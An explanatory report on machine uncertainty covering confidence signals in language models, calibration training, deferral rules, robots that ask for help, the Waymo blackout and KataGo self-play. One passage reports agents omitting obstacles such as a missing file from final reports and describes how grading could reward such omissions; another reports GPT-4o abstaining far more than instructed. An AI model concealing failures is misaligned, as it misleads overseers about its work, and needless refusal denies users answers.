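A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. If "90" has a probability of 0.6 and "minutes" then has 0.9, the answer "90 minutes" has a probability of 0.54. Some of the remaining probability may belong to "an hour and a half", which means the same thing. A low token probability can therefore reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the fact.

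Semantic entropy compares meanings instead. The operator samples several answers, sorts them into groups that mean the same thing (often with another language model as the judge), and computes

semantic entropy = −Σ_g p(g) log₂ p(g)

where p(g) is the share of answers in group g. Here are three possible outcomes with four samples:

| Sampled answers | Groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes; 1.5 hours; an hour and a half; ninety minutes | 4 | 0 bits |
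| 90 minutes; 1.5 hours; two hours; 120 minutes | 2 + 2 | 1 bit |
| 45 minutes; 90 minutes; two hours; three hours | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 2 bits |

Entropy computed from the exact wording would be 2 bits in every row, because no two answers are worded identically. Semantic entropy still does not detect an error that the model repeats in every sample. If the model learned the wrong charging time, all four samples may give that time, just as every member of an ensemble may fail to detect the crate that casts no shadow.

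A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity at one point in the text. It can use information that doesn't appear in the model's output, but training it requires labelled answers, and it may learn peculiarities of its training questions.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared three of these signals on Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, using 1,000 trivia questions. Here AUROC measures how well each signal ranks right answers above wrong ones.

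| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.55 |
| Entropy of the first token's probabilities | 0.70 |
| Probe, depending on its position in the network and the text | 0.62 to 0.84 |

The probe did best in the middle layers, at the last token of the answer. Cacioli also reports 0.999 for ten sampled answers, but computing that figure requires counting how many of the ten were correct, which an operator could not do without the answer key.

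### The first results, in 2022 and 2023

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) traces the topic to two papers from 2022. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues found that models could sometimes evaluate their own answers. They used P(True), the chance that a given answer is right, and P(IK), the chance that the model knows the answer. In the other paper, Lin, Hilton and Evans showed that training could teach a model to express calibrated uncertainty in words.

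Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. In the same year, Tian and colleagues found that the confidence a chat model states can predict whether its answer is correct better than its token probabilities do. Xiong and colleagues, however, found across a broad set of tests that models were systematically overconfident and that no single way of asking for their confidence worked best.

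### Do models act on their confidence?

A confidence signal that researchers can extract from a model may have no effect on what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by letting models decline to answer. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. Their main confidence measure was the token probability of the option chosen in the first round, after temperature scaling. Each option was a single digit, so differences in wording did not affect this measure.

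GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got 637 questions right in the first round. In the second round, when the prompt urged caution, it abstained on 566 questions and got 300 right and 134 wrong. It gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

First-round confidence was the best predictor of when GPT-4o would abstain. Its effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, question topic and phrasing, or how easily a search could find relevant text. The model was as likely to abstain as to answer at a confidence of about 77%.

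To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B:

1. They picked 25 questions on which the model strongly favoured its answer over abstaining, and 25 on which it favoured its answer only weakly. It had answered all 50 correctly.
2. They averaged the internal activity in each group and subtracted one average from the other.
3. They added this difference to the model's activity on new questions to raise its confidence, or subtracted it to lower it.

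The model abstained on 28.2% of questions with no push, on 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on answered questions fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme to 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, as the model answered questions it would otherwise have skipped.

This shows that the altered activity controls abstention, but calling that activity "confidence" is partly an interpretation. The researchers chose the two groups by how much the model preferred answering to abstaining, so the difference between them may partly encode readiness to abstain. The GPT-4o result does not have this problem, because its confidence measure came from a round with no option to abstain.

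Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it abstained far more than the instruction called for. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. Gemma mostly did not follow the instruction until the researchers reworded it.

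Verbal confidence was partly separate from the confidence given by token probabilities. Each model rated its own first-round answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 with token-probability confidence and were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. They still helped predict abstention in all four models after the researchers accounted for token probabilities and difficulty. So a model's decision to abstain can depend on a self-assessment that is less accurate than its token probabilities.

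Probes on Gemma 3 27B found no sign of hidden information in the model about which answers were right. Using its internal activity just before the answer, they predicted both kinds of confidence fairly well but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. The probe on the smaller Gemma reached 0.84, but it used activity from after the model had written an answer, and it was tested on different questions.

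### Stated confidence in small and large models

Small models tend to state nearly the same confidence every time. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 trivia questions, having preregistered the hypotheses and analysis. On average, the models gave 91.7% of their answers a confidence of 95% or more, although they got only 59% to 76% of the questions right. Two models never stated a confidence below 50%. All seven failed a screen for whether their stated confidence was informative enough to use.

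Asking the models for one of ten verbal categories did not help. With that prompt, five of them answered fewer than 5% of questions correctly, which Cacioli suspects was due to the prompt's wording. The numerical ratings were still slightly informative, since average confidence across the models was lower on harder questions. Other prompts might produce more informative ratings.

Training can also fail to fix the problem. In the Gemma 3 4B study, Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and trained the model to state a confidence that matched the share that were correct. Under the registered plan, training used only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so nearly every example had a target of 95%, and the model learned to write 95%. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points.

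In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli removed the filter, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model with randomly shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But the successful model almost always reported either 5% or 95% confidence, and it was right 22% and 77% of the time respectively. Its accuracy on the trivia questions also fell by 7.5 points. The result needs replication, but it shows that a model cannot learn to express doubt from examples that contain almost none.

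Larger and newer models can do much better without special training. Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions and sampled three extra answers to each to measure agreement.

| Signal | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True), stated in a second call | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three further samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |

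Agreement was the weakest signal because the models repeated their mistakes. All three extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. With so few errors, the exact AUROC values are uncertain. These were also general-knowledge questions that both models mostly got right, so stated confidence may not work as well on an unfamiliar subject.

The confidence scores also depended on how the researchers asked for them. When they kept the answers fixed and reworded the request in two ways that preserved its meaning, scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. The rewording alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8, so an operator who accepts answers above that threshold would make different decisions depending on the prompt.

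Errors in the answer key can make a model look overconfident when it is right. DeepSeek's accuracy was 86% under automatic marking and 91% after Meyer and colleagues checked its supposed errors by hand and dropped one disputed question.

### Why training can reward guessing

Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model is certain of 60 answers and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly.

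| Strategy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if errors cost nothing | Score if each error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Answer only when certain | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess can only help. If an error costs k points, answering pays on average only when the chance p of being right satisfies

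p − k(1 − p) > 0, which means p > k / (1 + k)

The break-even chance is 50% when an error costs 1 point and 75% when it costs 3.

The same arithmetic applies to training, because developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that this gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer, and an admission of ignorance the same reward as an error. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. On six other datasets, its accuracy barely changed, but its calibration error rose from 40 to 46 percentage points.

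### A reward for accurate confidence

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated probabilities that gives the best expected result to someone who states the true probability. Damani and colleagues added one, the Brier score, to the usual reward. Let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence:

reward = z − (q − z)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

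p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. The reward is then p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. Choosing an answer that is easy to predict as wrong therefore does not increase the reward.

| Stated confidence | Expected reward if the answer is right 25% of the time | Expected reward if it is right 60% of the time |
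|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 60% | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| 95% | −0.43 | 0.24 |

With the ordinary reward, the expected values would be 0.25 and 0.60 whatever confidence the model stated.

Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) gives the general formula, correctness minus a scoring-rule penalty, and notes that the proof covers only a particular class of rules. That class excludes the logarithmic rule because the rule's penalty has no upper limit. Under the logarithmic rule, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would earn more, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%.

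### What this training achieved

On HotpotQA, training with the Brier reward cut calibration error from 37 points to 3, while accuracy stayed about the same at 62%. On the six datasets outside the training task, the error was 21 points, compared with 46 for the ordinary reward and 40 for the untrained model, and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.68. Some of the model's skill at judging its own answers thus carried over to other subjects, but an error of 21 points is still large.

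*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from training with an algebraically equivalent reward. Calibration error on its factual questions fell from 38 points to 5. The model gave 89% of its wrong answers a confidence above 70% before training, and 4% afterwards.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a reason such training falls short. During reinforcement learning, a model learns only from the confidence values it writes. The three models they examined gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 50%, so training could rarely reward low values. One model trained with the Brier reward was 39.1% less accurate on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

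To fix this, they add a round of training on examples before the reinforcement learning begins. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 30% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 65% and a wrong one gets 15%, so the targets average 30% across all the answers. They use equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns its reasoning only from right answers but learns confidence from both right and wrong answers.

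Here are the average calibration errors, in percentage points, for an 8-billion-parameter model that trained only on mathematics:

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 47 |
| Reward for correctness only | 32 | 52 |
| Brier reward | 14 | 31 |
| Extra round, then Brier reward | 9 | 18 |

Wang and colleagues tried the extra round with five kinds of confidence-based reward. On general reasoning, it reduced calibration error for all five, from between 24 and 48 points to between 17 and 19. This stage of training left out the general reasoning subjects, but earlier training probably covered much of the material, so a subject entirely new to the model could be harder.

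### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a set of factual questions from business, law, health, software and other fields. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula excludes correct answers. A model that gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, gives 5 partial answers and declines 15 has a rate of 20/40, or 50%, although only 20% of its responses are wrong.

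In autumn 2026, the rate varied enormously among leading models:

| Model | Rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |

The Claude figure comes from Artificial Analysis' October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and the GPT-6.2 Astra figure comes from its November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

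A model with a high guessing rate can still answer more questions correctly than one with a low rate. The benchmark's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 54 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 48 for Claude Opus 5.5. Together with the guessing rates, these scores imply that Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Opus got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Users might prefer Opus if they can easily check its answers and Carbon if they can't. The guessing rate also favors models that decline to answer, since a model that declined every question would score 0%.

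Rates have fallen for some developers' models. In November 2025, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported rates of 81% for GPT-5, 64% for Grok 4 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. GPT-6.2 Astra had a higher rate of 59%, but this may not mean that it guesses more, because in October Artificial Analysis removed benchmark questions that had become too easy.

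### Agents that forecast their own success

An agent that works for hours could save its user much wasted effort by estimating its chance of success before it starts. As with P(IK), the model has to judge an attempt it has not made yet. This is harder than judging a single answer because small errors compound. If a task has 50 steps that must all succeed, and each has an independent 98% chance, the whole task succeeds 36% of the time. An agent that estimates 99% per step will forecast 61%. Real agents can often notice and repair mistakes, which raises the chance of success but makes it harder to calculate. Good calibration on short questions is little evidence that these forecasts are accurate, so they have to be checked against finished tasks.

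An agent could also revise its forecast as it works. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker for uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning, when there is still time to look something up. The rewards were:

| Outcome | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If the answer has a probability p of being right, its average score is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it. Adding the marker therefore raises the average score when p is below about 57%, assuming that writing it does not change the answer.

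Averaged over six factual datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but the share of responses that ended with an answer in the required form also rose, from 59% to nearly 100%, which alone could explain the gain in accuracy. The experiment used short factual questions, so it is only indirect evidence about agents on long tasks.

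A forecast is of limited use if the agent's final report leaves out what went wrong. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

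A scoring rule might not discourage such omissions. Suppose an agent cannot find a file of flight records, completes its analysis without it and reports 95% confidence. If the grader does not notice the gap and accepts 95% of such work, the agent's confidence is perfectly calibrated to the grader's decisions, and training would reinforce it.

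## What should a system do once it reports doubt?

A report of doubt prevents an error only if it changes what happens next. The simplest change is deferral, in which the drone hands the decision to a person or a simpler fallback. Deferral has drawbacks, so the drone needs a rule for when to defer.

### The deferral rule

Let p be the chance that the drone's own decision is wrong, E the cost of an error and D the cost of handing over. Acting costs p · E on average. Handing over costs D, if the person always decides correctly. The drone should therefore hand over when

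p · E > D, which means p > D / E

If an error causes a loss E of 100 and a handover causes a loss D of 2, the threshold for handing over is D/E, or 2%. If the operator gets a share h of these decisions wrong, the threshold rises to D/E + h, so an operator who errs 1% of the time raises it to 3%.

The rule needs the true chance of error, but the drone has only its own estimate. Suppose the operator never errs and the true chance is always ten times the reported one:

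| Reported chance of error | True chance | What the drone does | Average cost | Cost of the better choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | Acts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 10% | Acts | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 1.9% | 19% | Acts | 19 | 2 | 17 |
| 3% | 30% | Hands over | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Over 1,000 landings with a reported risk of 1%, the engineers would expect 10 errors at a total cost of 1,000. They would instead get 100 errors at a cost of 10,000. Handing over every landing would have cost 2,000. Overestimates of risk do less damage because they can only cause needless handovers, which cost at most 2 each.

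The engineers could lower the threshold to 0.2% if the ratio were constant, but in the calibration tests described earlier, stated confidence usually became less accurate as inputs moved further from the training data. A correction based on familiar flights is therefore likely to be too small for unfamiliar ones.

### Why most alarms are false

False alarms outnumbered correct ones in the earlier example of the camera frames, and the rarer the novelty, the worse this gets. If only 1 situation in 10,000 is novel, the same detector, which catches 95% of novel cases and flags 5% of familiar ones, raises 95 correct alarms and 49,995 false ones in a million situations. The share of alarms that are right is

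95 / (95 + 49,995) = 0.19%

The detector would raise about 526 false alarms for every real one, so an operator would be likely to start ignoring its alarms. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector could flag only about 1 in 10,500 familiar situations.

Even if every novel situation would end in an error, handing over to the operator at each alarm would cost about 100,000 and prevent errors that would cost 9,500. Responding to an alarm therefore saves at most 0.19 on average, so the response has to cost less than that. The drone could take a second photograph from another angle, which might cost 0.05. If the check on that photograph has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, about 90 real alarms and 2,500 false ones remain. About 3.5% of the remaining alarms are real, which is above the 2% threshold, so calling the operator is worthwhile. The photographs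 and calls together cost about 7,700 and prevent errors that would cost about 9,000.

The calculation depends on that independence. A second photograph from the same spot would probably contain the same glare and trigger the same false alarm.

### Slowing down, falling back and stopping

Each response suits a different kind of doubt and can fail in its own way:

| Response | What it offers | When it fails |
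|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Can remove the doubt cheaply | The new reading shares the old one's fault |
| Slow down | More time to detect a problem and react | The machine needs speed to stay stable or out of the way |
| Switch to a simple controller | Behaviour that engineers can check in advance | The switch comes too late, or both controllers use the same faulty sensor |
| Stop | No new actions based on a doubtful decision | The stopping place is itself dangerous |
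| Ask a person | Knowledge that the machine lacks | The person is slow, busy or equally unsure |

A fallback controller does less than the learned policy but is easier to analyse. For the drone, it might only brake, hover and descend. Engineers work out the conditions from which the fallback can still avoid a collision, and a monitor switches to it before the drone leaves those conditions. This is called a Simplex architecture. It lets the drone use a learned policy that is too complicated to verify, as long as the monitor and the fallback are sound.

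Suppose the drone flies at 6 m/s, the fallback brakes at 4 m/s², and switching takes half a second. The drone covers 3 m during the switch and 4.5 m while braking, so the monitor must act at least 7.5 m before an obstacle. If the alarm comes a second late, as some detectors' alarms do, the drone travels another 6 m. At 3 m/s it needs only 2.6 m to switch and stop, so slowing down at the first mild doubt can keep the other responses available.

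Stopping can be dangerous. A hovering drone drains its battery, and a car that stops in traffic becomes an obstacle. Engineers have to choose a safe stopping place for each situation, and the machine may need to make several more decisions to reach it.

### A robot that asks for help

A robot that can ask a person for help has to determine when to ask and what to ask about. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo ("know when you don't know"), a planner that does both for robots that take spoken or written instructions.

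1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses among the five by letter. Its probability for each letter is its confidence in that option.
3. Conformal prediction keeps every option whose confidence passes a threshold. The researchers set this threshold with 400 labelled examples.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose among them.

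If a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter, the robot may be unable to rule out either bowl and ask which one the person means.

Tasks with several steps need a stricter test. A 75% guarantee on each of three independent steps would leave only a 42% chance of getting all three right. Ren and colleagues therefore score each calibration task by the step where the model was least confident in the right option. If that step passes the threshold, the others do too, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

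KnowNo was tested on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. It was compared with a simpler method that adds options, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability reaches a set threshold. The simpler method was tuned to match KnowNo's planning success.

| Task and target | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Decisions that needed help |
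|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo nearly doubled the share of sorting tasks completed, but a person had to help at least once in 92% of trials. The test instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so ordinary use might need fewer questions. In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan 87% of the time but completed the task 76% of the time. The guarantee covers the choice of plan, not the robot's ability to carry it out.

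A worse language model leads to more requests for help. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content, planning success stayed at 87%, but the robot needed help on 86% of kitchen tasks instead of 67%.

The guarantee requires calibration examples from the same source as the new tasks, an accurate text description of the scene, and correct answers from the person. The last condition is reasonable for KnowNo because most of its uncertainty is about what the person wants. It is less reasonable for a drone above an unfamiliar roofing material, because the operator may not recognize the material either.

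### Fewer questions, and better ones

Later planners ask less often. *Introspective Planning* (2024) reports that KnowNo asked many more unnecessary questions than the paper's own method at the same target success rates. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to work with conformal prediction. Its prediction sets kept their intended coverage even on missions from a different source than the calibration data, though the standard theory does not guarantee this. According to *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), robust versions of conformal prediction can allow for such a change in the data without becoming too cautious, if the change is small.

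Conformal prediction may also be a poor fit for robots that act continuously. *INSIGHT* (2025) tracks the token probabilities of a robot's control model over time to decide when the robot should request help. A model trained on detailed labels of when the robot needed help was the most reliable trigger, while conformal prediction was useful mainly as a baseline.

Asking the person a question doesn't help if the robot can't do what they want. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this by checking what the robot's policy can do. The policy proposes ten action sequences, a world model predicts their outcomes, and a vision-language model describes each outcome in words. A second vision-language model compares these descriptions with the instruction, and conformal prediction selects the plausible ones, with "none of the above" as an extra option. The robot acts if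 one outcome remains and asks a question if several do. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to correct it by physically steering the arm, and later trains on the correction.

This reduced the physical work for people. The table gives the average share of a run's steps in which a person intervened.

| Task | Act, ask or learn | Person decides when to step in | Ensemble disagreement triggers a request |
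|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in a bin | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Insert a block | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Put a nut on a peg (simulated) | 6% | 20% | 27% |

Disagreement led to so many requests partly because there are many good ways to grasp a cup, so the proposed movements can differ even when none of them would fail. The comparison slightly favours the new method, since Yuan and colleagues count each question as a single step however long the answer takes. Their guarantee also depends on the descriptions matching what the actions would really do. If the world model wrongly predicts that the block will fit, the robot may go ahead without asking.

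### What a machine should tell its partner

When an operator has to choose a machine for a whole mission, a question about one decision comes too late to help. In 2019, the US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning, which aimed to have machines tell their human partners, in plain terms, what they can do, under which conditions and with how much experience.

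DARPA gave the example of choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One can tell a person from an object with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times, while the other is 99% accurate but has done it fewer than 100 times. If we treat these records as 900 correct out of 1,000 and 99 out of 100, the 95% confidence intervals are about 88% to 92% for the first car and 95% to 100% for the second. The second car is therefore the better choice if the night resembles those in its record. The amount of experience matters more when the accuracies are closer.

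In their research on machine self-confidence, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues at the University of Colorado proposed dividing the report further, into five parts: whether the machine has interpreted the task correctly, how well its model fits the world, how well its planner solves that model, what range of outcomes it predicts, and how it has done on similar tasks. A single percentage would merge these. If the drone predicts a 95% chance of a safe delivery but its model has never included strong crosswinds, the operator needs both facts, because the 95% is calculated from that model.

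Tests with people suggest that reports of doubt help when the person can act on them. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 flight instructors use a decision aid for icing in a flight simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half also saw its current confidence. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse a first response that was not working.

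Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found a limit to this benefit when they asked people to predict strangers' incomes with a model's advice. Participants who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was high, but their final answers were no more accurate. They had little knowledge that the model lacked. This corresponds to a high h in the deferral rule. If the drone and the operator would each be wrong on 30% of the drone's doubtful cases, handing those cases over adds work without reducing errors.

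The wording of doubt also affects how people respond. In an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a language model. When the model's answers began with "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with the model less often and answered more accurately, although they still accepted some of its wrong answers. An impersonal phrase, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker and statistically insignificant effect.

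### The San Francisco blackout

All of these studies involve one person and one machine, or at most a few. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis began to need help all at once.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm its choice. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) explains that the worker advises on the safest action but does not take control. The car waits for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

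Waymo (2026) reports in a filing with California's transport regulator that some signals were out by noon, but that its cars had no notable difficulty with them in the first hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal, and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for replies, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The city's records show trouble both before and after that hour. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes three incidents that affected the fire department:

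- Crews sent to the substation fire at 2:18 p.m. had to move a Waymo car that was blocking the way for other units.
- A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes.
- Another blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city first told driverless-car companies to avoid the area.

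Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which stopped new rides but did not clear the cars already in the streets.

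SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account of a later city hearing, puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500. That figure appears to be a count of stops rather than cars. Waymo had 829 cars in the area between noon and 11 p.m., and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on by themselves after over 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve them in at least 63 cases. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

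### When every car doubts at once

A few remote workers can serve many cars if the cars need help at different times. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many workers it has per car, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 800 cars each send one request for help per 100 minutes of driving, and a worker takes one minute to answer each request. That makes about eight requests a minute, which 12 workers can handle with little waiting.

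Now suppose a blackout makes every car send a request once per 10 minutes of driving. The twelve workers still answer only 12 requests a minute, so once the queue has built up, each of the 800 cars gets an answer about every 67 minutes (800/12). It drives for 10 of those minutes and stands still for the other 57. About 680 cars are stationary at any moment, even though each request is as reasonable as it would be on a normal day.

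The doubts were correlated because the cars ran the same software and met the same unusual condition. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have exposed this, nor would measuring the average rate of requests over a normal month. Smaller outages had not overwhelmed the system.

The deferral rule also has to change, because the penalty for a handover now depends on how many other cars are requesting one. Suppose an error has a penalty of 100, and a handover has a penalty of 2 with a one-minute wait, plus 1 for each further minute in a traffic lane. A 57-minute wait then brings the handover penalty to 58, so the rule would keep the car driving unless its chance of error exceeded 58%. No one should accept that, so the car needs another option. If it can pull over to the kerb at a penalty of 5, it should do so whenever its chance of error is above 5%, and drive on otherwise.

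In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that there should be a minimum standard for the "minimal risk condition", the state a car is supposed to reach when it can no longer continue. If a car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Smith would arguably put it in a lower class of automation. Smith also warns that poor handling of a queue can make delays spiral, and that cars can block one another, so the order in which workers free them matters. A larger disaster could cut the wireless link as well, leaving cars unable to ask for help.

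Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, told Mexico Business News that the episode looked like an "operational management failure". His view fits the 7,000 successful crossings, since the cars could mostly handle dark signals and the trouble came when they reported more doubts at once than the company could deal with.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives every car there the context it lacked and reduces the number of requests, because a single power outage explains hundreds of separate doubts. At the hearing, Waymo apologised and described more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first. According to SFCTA, the company would not disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more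 capacity to respond.

The blackout marker does not help with other shared causes of doubt, such as flooding. On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after cars stopped on flooded streets (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets*, 2026). In May, it had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one of them entered a flooded road in San Antonio instead of stopping.

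The cars in a fleet can also all be overconfident in the same situation. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 after they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Six days earlier, three had entered an active closure on Route 101. An alert that counts requests for help cannot catch such failures if the cars' uncertainty estimates stay too low to trigger a request.

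## What happens when an opponent creates the unfamiliar situation?

The blackout, floods and roadworks that Waymo's cars handled badly arose by chance, but an opponent can look for situations in which a system fails and then create them. Researchers have studied this closely with KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at every move, so its games show how accurate a confidence estimate remains when someone is trying to make it wrong.

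### How self-play trains an estimate of winning

Like AlphaZero, KataGo searches ahead with the help of a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who will win. Training repeats four steps:

1. KataGo plays games against itself, searching before each move.
2. The network learns to predict the moves that the search preferred.
3. It also learns to predict, from each position, who went on to win.
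4. The improved network plays the next games.

KataGo learns to estimate its chance of winning from games it plays against itself, over 95 million of them in the current training run. Positions that a good player would avoid seldom come up in these games, and more self-play adds few examples of them.

Self-play can also leave an error uncorrected. If the network wrongly rates a group of stones as safe, its opponent in training rates the group the same way and is unlikely to attack it. The group survives, which seems to confirm the rating. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect that playing only an identical opponent discourages exploration in this way. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) examined self-play in Connect Four and Chomp, where a solver can give the correct result of a position. The trained programs played strongly but made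 mistakes early in the game that gave up winning positions, and such errors can distort the data for all later training.

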